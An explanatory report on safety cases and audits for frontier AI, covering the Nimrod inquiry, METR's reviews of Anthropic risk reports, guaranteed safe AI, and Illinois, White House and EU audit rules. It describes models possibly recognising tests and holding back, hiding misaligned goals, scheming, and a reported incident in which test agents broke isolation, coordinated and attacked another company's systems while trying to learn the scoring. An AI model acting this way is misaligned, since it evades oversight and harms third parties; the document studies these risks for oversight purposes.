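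Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his conclusion that writing the safety case had essentially become a "tick-box" exercise. People who already believed the aircraft was safe had little reason to search for hazards.

The 30 years were also weaker evidence than they seemed. If the fleet had flown 300,000 hours without such a fire, for example, that would only have ruled out, with 95% confidence, rates above one fire per 100,000 hours. Any hours flown before engineers added the refuelling equipment provided no evidence about that equipment.

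QinetiQ was separate from those who wrote the safety case, but its involvement did not prevent the case from being bad. The inquiry found significant failures at all three organisations and criticised ten individuals by name, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. The inquiry also found faults, such as excessive length, in many of the ministry's other safety cases. In a statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent airworthiness authority.

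### A short case that a model lacks a dangerous capability

Interest in safety cases for frontier models grew quickly after 2024, when two groups of researchers, led by Clymer and by Buhl, proposed them. The UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention them in their safety frameworks. One common type is the inability argument, that a model could not cause a certain harm even if someone wanted it to. Another is the control argument, that safeguards would stop the model from causing the harm even if it tried.

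For example, the main claim of an inability argument could be that, for the next six months, a model cannot replace the specialist knowledge a well-funded team needs to design a new biological weapon.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Why it may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The team would need expert help with at least one of four tasks | Interviews with specialists | There may be a route that avoids all four |
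| 2. A model that could help with these tasks would do well on the tests | Specialists compare the tests with real projects | Tests last hours and projects last months |
| 3. The model does much worse than experts on the tests | Scores from specialist graders | There are few graders, and they may disagree |
| 4. Nobody will get much better results from the model within six months | Testers try other prompts, better tools and more working time | Outsiders may find a method the testers missed |
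| 5. The model did its best | Checks of its reasoning during the tests | It may have recognised the tests and held back |

The argument needs all five claims. If an analyst thinks each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%, or about 23% if the claims are independent. To guarantee that this chance is below 1%, the analyst's doubts would have to average less than 0.2% per claim. The main claim could still be true if a supporting claim failed, but the safety case would no longer show it.

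The fourth claim is the weakest because it covers everything that anyone else could get the model to do, and the tests show only what it did for these testers. A single clever user can refute it, and new tools appear every month.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found similar weaknesses in a real decision. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace highly specialised experts in designing and deploying new chemical or biological weapons. The review agrees that this is probably right, but objects that the judgement may have relied on fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. On one automated test, the review estimates that human participants had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, so more resources might have raised the model's score. Anthropic also reported no outside check of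 its conclusion, although it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to assess other risks.

### What METR disputed in Anthropic's risk report

In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage work. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk* calls it the first document similar to a safety case from a model developer. Anthropic published a broader risk report in February 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, examined one section of it in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

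In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. It reasoned that the model could not yet automate AI research, an ability Anthropic treats as an early sign of what models can do in other fields. Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

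The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have looked as reassuring as if they had all thought it impossible. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%".

Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, so METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Following up only on the worrying answers could also bias the result, though METR saw no sign of strong pressure. The survey's title and introduction may also have encouraged reassuring answers, because they told employees that the survey would help decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold.

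METR also disputed the reasoning. It argued that AI research could speed up dramatically without full automation, for example if models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction. It also said Anthropic had given no explicit argument that models would automate AI research before they could do dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original report. Some of the evidence that persuaded METR existed only because Anthropic had already released the model, so that evidence could not have justified the release.

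Anthropic's separate report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 included a claim much like the fifth in the table, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its testers. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR marked its view of this claim as "uncertain", because the evidence about the model's ability to conceal its reasoning was limited. METR also worried that the model might have recognised the alignment tests, but still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible.

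Anthropic could veto METR's review of the research section but removed nothing. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive details. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust with the power to request an outside review had not requested one for Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026.

### The 2026 critique and possible replies

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but little of the practice. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when design begins and update it until the product is retired. Most AI safety cases are arguments that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of design decisions made over years, and firing birds into it is only one check among many. For an AI model,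 comparable decisions might include keeping dangerous material out of the training data or rejecting a design whose reasoning people cannot read.

Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in published examples. In one template, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect them. Clymer and colleagues limit their proposal to disasters that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once it can do that much harm.

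The work that Feakins and colleagues criticise already addresses part of their objection. Clymer and colleagues wrote that their method could also guide decisions about whether to continue training. A later paper by Hilton and colleagues proposed a separate safety case for the first stage of training. Feakins and colleagues object that this separates stages that affect one another. Developers could also reply that they have much less control over a model's design than engine makers have over an engine's. Nobody knows which training decisions make a model safe, so a safety case has to rely more on tests of the finished model.

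Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues respond that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. The Nimrod safety case shows that Greenblatt's worry is realistic, since the people who wrote it spent four years gathering support for something they already believed.

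Feakins and colleagues offer their own sample argument, which addresses two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. It uses evidence from before, during and after release. The argument makes it easier to see what is missing, but it doesn't establish how low the risk must be. For example, they cite a training method that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the remaining risk. They acknowledge that frontier AI lacks the industry standards that engineers in other fields use to derive such limits.

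### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards guaranteed safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose quantitative mathematical guarantees. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the modelled world. A specification could, for example, set an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, as Ammann describes in *Safeguarded AI*.

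Suppose an AI system controls an electricity grid. In this simplified world model, a disturbance raises the strain on the grid from level 0, which is normal, to level 1. Each minute after that, the strain falls by one level with a probability of 90% and rises by one level with a probability of 10%. The disturbance ends at level 0, and level 5 is a blackout. The proof relies on a certificate, which here is a score for each level:

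| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (blackout) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1/59,049 | 1/6,561 | 1/729 | 1/81 | 1/9 | 1 |

The verifier checks that a blackout scores 1, that no score is negative, and that the expected score a minute later is never higher than the current one. At level 2, for example, the expected score is

0.1 × 1/81 + 0.9 × 1/6,561 = 1/729

which equals the current score. By a standard theorem, the probability of ever reaching a blackout is then at most the score at the start. A disturbance that starts at level 1 therefore leads to a blackout at most once in 6,561 times.

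When the controller is a neural network, good scores can be very hard to find, but they are much easier to check. An AI system could search for the scores and a small, trusted program could check them, so nobody would have to trust the AI system. The proof also covers every sequence of events in the world model, so it avoids the enormous number of trials that testing would need.

The guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, as with the proofs about collision-avoidance networks. If the strain actually rises 20% of the time, the probability of a blackout from level 1 is 1 in 341, about 19 times the proven limit. By the conservative reasoning of Bishop and colleagues, an engineer who is 99% sure of the world model should assume that a blackout will happen if the model is wrong, and so could claim only that the probability of a blackout is at most about 1%. Engineers can test and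 improve a model of a power grid, but a model of everything people might do with a chatbot's answers would be far harder to build or check.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government, began its Safeguarded AI programme in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director. ARIA originally planned to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

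In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme meant to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have many of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA moved £18 million to software tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann, now the director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

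By May 2026, ARIA had committed all the money for tools but had some left for applications. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* page still listed it as open in early December 2026.

The first applications are in cybersecurity. An earlier US military project, HACMS, showed that software with mathematical proofs of correctness could withstand sustained attacks by testers, even on a crewed helicopter. Such proofs have taken too much work to write for large systems, but ARIA hopes AI agents can write them faster. Dalrymple suggested starting with a firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

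If an AI agent writes a firewall and a proof that it works, people can rely on the proof without trusting the agent, because a separate program checks it. Such a firewall would help defend against attackers who use AI, but the proof covers only the firewall and would not show that the agent is safe to release. Guarantees for learned controllers, like the one in the grid example, remain a later goal.

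### Three steps out of eight

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps and object that guaranteed safe AI covers only three of them. The middle column below applies their steps to the grid example.

| Step | For an AI grid controller | In the proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | How the lines, weather and sensors behave | Yes, the world model |
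| 2. State what the system must do | Match supply to demand | No |
| 3. Analyse the hazards | It might cut off a hospital to save the rest of the grid | No |
| 4. Set safety requirements | A limit on the probability of a blackout | Yes, the safety specification |
| 5. Validate the requirements | Check that they deal with every hazard, including the hospital | No |
| 6. Specify how the system works | When it may switch off a line | No |
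| 7. Build and verify it | Prove that it stays within the limit | Yes, the verifier |
| 8. Write the assurance case | Explain why all this justifies switching it on | No |

Bloomfield and Rushby consider steps 3, 5 and 8 the most important, most difficult and most likely to go wrong. If nobody thinks of the hospital in step 3, the controller could cut off the hospital's power even if the proof about blackouts is valid. They accept that the missing steps may be implicit in the proposal, but want engineers to give them explicit attention.

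If aviation's software accidents come from faulty requirements, better proofs would have prevented few of them. The proposal is more useful for learned software, which is also hard to verify. ARIA's newer plan partly addresses faulty requirements too, with tools to help people find hidden assumptions and overlooked cases in a specification, and monitors that check whether the real world still matches the world model.

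Bloomfield and Rushby object more broadly to the safety frameworks of companies and governments. Apart from guaranteed safe AI, the approaches they examined rely on weak tests and on adjusting the model itself, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. They would put an independent guard around the model and treat the model's users and update process as parts of the system.

Since a general-purpose model can be used in many settings, the companies that build products on it have to complete the first five steps for each use. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking which general claims about a model would help those companies most. One might be a claim about how often the model obeys instructions hidden in a document. A hospital and a bank could both use that figure, but each would still have to work out what harm such an instruction could do in its own setting.

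## Independent audits of AI developers

METR could review Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic agreed to it. As of December 2026, no law in force in the United States or the European Union requires frontier AI developers to submit their safety work to an outside audit. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and six large companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of 2026.

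| Arrangement | Who picks and pays the checker | What the checker examines | Standard | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | Compliance and internal controls | The act and the developer's own framework | No regulator, whatever the audit finds |
| California and New York | No audit required | – | – | No regulator |
| White House accord | The developer | Whether internal controls work | Standards the companies have yet to set | The developer |
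| EU, high-risk uses | The developer, where the law requires an outside body | The system and its documentation | The AI Act and technical standards | The outside body or a national authority |
| EU, general-purpose models | The European Commission, if it decides to evaluate a model | Compliance and serious risks | The AI Act | The Commission, after release |

### Audits under the Illinois law

Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The act applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its audit requirement covers only those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the act mostly follows the laws of California and New York, which require safety frameworks and incident reports but no audit.

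The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to experts in the safety of frontier models. It may see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer published in redacted form, but the developer can require the auditor to read this material at the developer's premises and can forbid note-taking.

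The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the part of the act on safety frameworks and public reports. Because the main duty in that part is to write a framework and follow it, the auditor largely checks whether the developer kept its own promises. For example, if a developer commits in its framework to testing every new model's ability to help with biological weapons before release, the auditor can check whether it ran the tests, but the act does not set a passing result. The required audit does not cover the duty to report safety incidents, which is in a different part of the act.

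Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also get the redacted copy, and if they ask to see the report itself, the developer may still redact it. The developer may redact only to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with other laws, and must justify the redactions. Still, the officials who enforce the law might not see the details of the most serious findings.

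The Illinois General Assembly made it a violation for a developer to skip the audit or break its own framework, so an auditor's report could lead to a fine. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that needs an audit, $1 million is about 0.2% of yearly revenue. An auditor's report could not directly stop a release. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in Illinois, but the statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts and contains no evidence of safety.

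### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
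2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone corrects the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop frontier models, have not signed it.

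The companies agreed on the first deadlines at a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. It will have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have its board committee meet by the same date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

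Under this schedule, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor will apply. If the auditor helps write those standards during that month, it will later be judging its own work, a conflict Desai (2026) warns about in *Schellman CEO*. She also objects that the accord does not define independence or who is qualified to assess a developer, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her criticism is sound, although she runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from strict rules on qualifications.

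The federal government can also examine some models before release, if the developer agrees. An executive order from June 2026 set up a 30-day window in which national security agencies can get early access to models with strong hacking abilities. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

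### The European rules

The EU's AI Act is stricter about certain uses of AI than about the most capable models. A system for a "high-risk" use, such as screening job applicants, must pass a conformity assessment before anyone may sell it. This is a check that the system meets the act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

Developers do their own assessments for most of the high-risk uses the act lists. Some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features need an outside assessor, called a notified body. So does AI in products that already need one, such as many medical devices. A national authority approves each notified body, but the manufacturer chooses which one to use and pays it. Unlike an auditor in Illinois, a notified body can keep a product off the market by refusing a certificate.

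These duties were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A general-purpose model needs no conformity assessment. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice also promise to use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

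### A plan for auditing whole companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a much more demanding kind of audit. More than 40 people contributed, though not all of them endorsed every claim. Some work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

An auditor would first verify what a company says about its safety and security, then compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. The audit would cover four kinds of risk:

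- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, such as a model pursuing the wrong goal
- theft of models or of users' data
- social harms, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm

The Illinois act is narrower. It concerns only catastrophic risks, with the same casualty and damage figures as California's law.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a test of one product can miss the main danger. For example, a developer's public chatbot might refuse nearly every request for help with a cyberattack while 2,000 employees use a version without those safeguards. An auditor who tested only the chatbot would give a good report, but one who examined the company would also ask who can use the internal version, who monitors its users, and how well the company protects it from theft.

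The plan defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor depends heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and, soon, level 2 for the leading developers. They consider levels 3 and 4 currently impossible for technical and organisational reasons.

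Suppose a company says that a filter screens every request about dangerous viruses. A level 1 auditor might send test requests to the product and read the company's description of the filter. A level 2 auditor might also inspect the filter's records and interview the staff who run it. A level 4 auditor would need some way to prove that the system the company showed is the one its customers use. Unlike aviation's design assurance levels, these levels grade the audit rather than the developer's work, so a company could do badly in a level 2 audit.

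Auditors would get access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff. To protect secrets, the company could show the most sensitive material to only a few auditors on its premises, or have an AI system summarise it. An audit is more informative if the auditors choose which material to examine. If a company had failed to follow up 1% of its 10,000 safety alerts, an auditor who picked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one such failure. If the company picked the 300, finding no failures would be very weak evidence that it had followed up the rest.

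An auditor's conclusion can become outdated within days if a company changes its model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions no longer apply. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as safety culture periodically, review major releases and serious incidents as they happened, and monitor the product automatically in between.

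To keep auditors independent, the plan would require them to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. If each of five auditors independently had a 70% chance of reporting a certain problem, there would be an 83% chance that at least one would not report it. A company that could learn their views in advance would hire an auditor who would not report it. The Illinois act has no waiting period and no rule against shopping for auditors.

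### Evidence that outside review changes conduct

An audit makes a model safer only if someone acts on the findings. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, looked for public evidence that AI companies act on such findings. Its lead author, Stephen Casper, had also contributed to the auditing plan.

Casper and his colleagues collected 449 evaluations of frontier models from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers classified 211 of the 1,120 separate findings in these evaluations as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that could count as a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

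They then searched for a specific and proportionate response to each of the 179 findings, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and linked it to the finding. They found none for 154 of the findings (86%). Governments had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, but only one case led to binding action.

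The 86% may overstate the share of findings that companies ignored, because a company may have corrected a problem without announcing it, or announced the correction without crediting the outsiders. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, for example, they would have responded to about 57% of the significant findings. The researchers also had to judge what counts as a proportionate response. The 25 documented responses do not prove that outside review caused the improvements, because the companies might have found the problems themselves.

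The study does support the narrower conclusion that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company acted. British nuclear rules, by contrast, require the company to act on independent checkers' findings. Casper and his colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended similar formal steps for AI. The Illinois act requires auditors to make recommendations where appropriate but does not require the developer to follow them.

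METR's investigation of an incident at OpenAI shows what outsiders can learn with good access. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into another company's systems. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

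Nobody could have learned this from using OpenAI's public products. METR had to examine OpenAI's records of what the agents had written and done. But METR's investigation began after the break-in, and METR described it as brief. As a private organisation, METR had no legal power to demand records or order changes. Its findings about the agents' aims also depend on how accurately the agents' written reasoning reflects the causes of their behaviour, which is hard to check.

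### Proposed regulators

Several proposals would give outside reviewers more authority by copying institutions from other industries.

One option is **an industry body under government supervision**, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that US stockbroking firms have to join and pay for. FINRA writes rules, examines its members and can fine or expel them, while a government agency supervises it. An AI version could pay enough to attract experts and change its rules faster than a legislature can, but the largest developers could shape the rules to suit themselves. Under the White House accord, companies will meet regularly to set standards, but the accord gives no government agency power over those standards and provides no way to expel a company that breaks them.

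**Accreditation of auditors.** A clearinghouse could check auditors' qualifications, publish a list of approved ones and remove those who did poor work. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with several grades of certificate and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" whose standards would need government approval. They compare this nonprofit to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. Such a body would address Desai's complaint that anyone can claim to be an independent assessor. It would not judge AI models, so developers would still decide whether to release them.

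**Resident examiners.** The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, and bank regulators assign permanent teams to the largest banks. Examiners inside an AI company could watch the company make decisions and see models it used only internally. Like Boeing's unit members, they would work beside the people they checked, but the government would employ them. They would still need the power to require fixes. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had not yet resolved 31 warnings from the Federal Reserve's supervisors.

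**Approval before release.** Under a system like the FDA's for new drugs, a developer could not release a model until a regulator had reviewed the evidence. This design gives the regulator the clearest power of the four to stop a dangerous model in time, but it is also the slowest. The FDA aims to review most ordinary applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them, whereas Anthropic released three versions of Mythos 5 in about five months in 2026. A regulator could approve some updates in advance, as the FDA does for medical AI, but it would first have to decide what result a model must achieve. A rule on releases would also not address dangers from models that a company uses only internally.

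These designs can work together. Accreditation is probably the easiest to start with, because an industry body or a licensing agency would also need competent auditors. Accreditation alone would do little about the unanswered findings in the Belfer study, because someone needs the authority to demand a response.

### Objections to compulsory audits

A common objection is that auditors have no agreed standard to apply. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it is to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and finds little agreement on which risks matter most. Supporters of audits can reply that an auditor doesn't need to know how much risk is acceptable to establish useful facts, such as whether a safeguard was switched on or whether managers saw a bad test result before a release. This reply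 justifies auditing companies' claims, but a clean audit should not be treated as a certificate of safety, because a company that promises very little could pass without its systems being safe.

Few people can do this work, either. The accord's six signatories gave themselves four weeks to hire auditors, so they will all be looking at the same time. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and professional auditors know how to examine controls and evidence, but that neither background is enough to assess everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations form consortia or subcontract the parts they cannot do. That would broaden the skills available for each audit, but it would not create more experts. If demand grows much faster than the supply of skilled auditors, companies will probably get shallow audits, the "checkbox exercise" that Brundage and colleagues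 warn about.

Auditors who depend on their clients for income have a reason to be lenient, a milder version of the problem with delegation at Boeing. A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues in 2013, tested a remedy. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, though the true figures were usually higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less.

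The same remedy might work less well for AI, because the safety of a model is much harder to measure again than pollution is. But it would be fairly simple to try. Illinois already plans to divide the cost of administering its act among the large developers. It could collect audit fees in the same way and assign the auditors itself. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

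Another objection is that models change too quickly for a yearly audit. By the time an audit report is published, customers may no longer use the model it describes. Setting expiry dates for findings and conducting reviews after major changes would help. Desai describes a new certification for AI agents that includes retesting every quarter. An annual audit is still useful for matters that change slowly, such as who has the authority to delay a release.

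Finally, audits could favour large companies, which can spread the cost over more revenue. A $2 million audit would take 0.4% of the annual revenue of a company that makes $500 million, but 10% for one that makes $20 million. Illinois avoids this by exempting companies with annual revenue below $500 million, but this also exempts any small developer with a dangerous model. Smaller companies may face the cost anyway if customers start to insist on audits. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when buying AI, especially for health and defence, while Desai would match the requirements to the risk so that smaller firms can take part.
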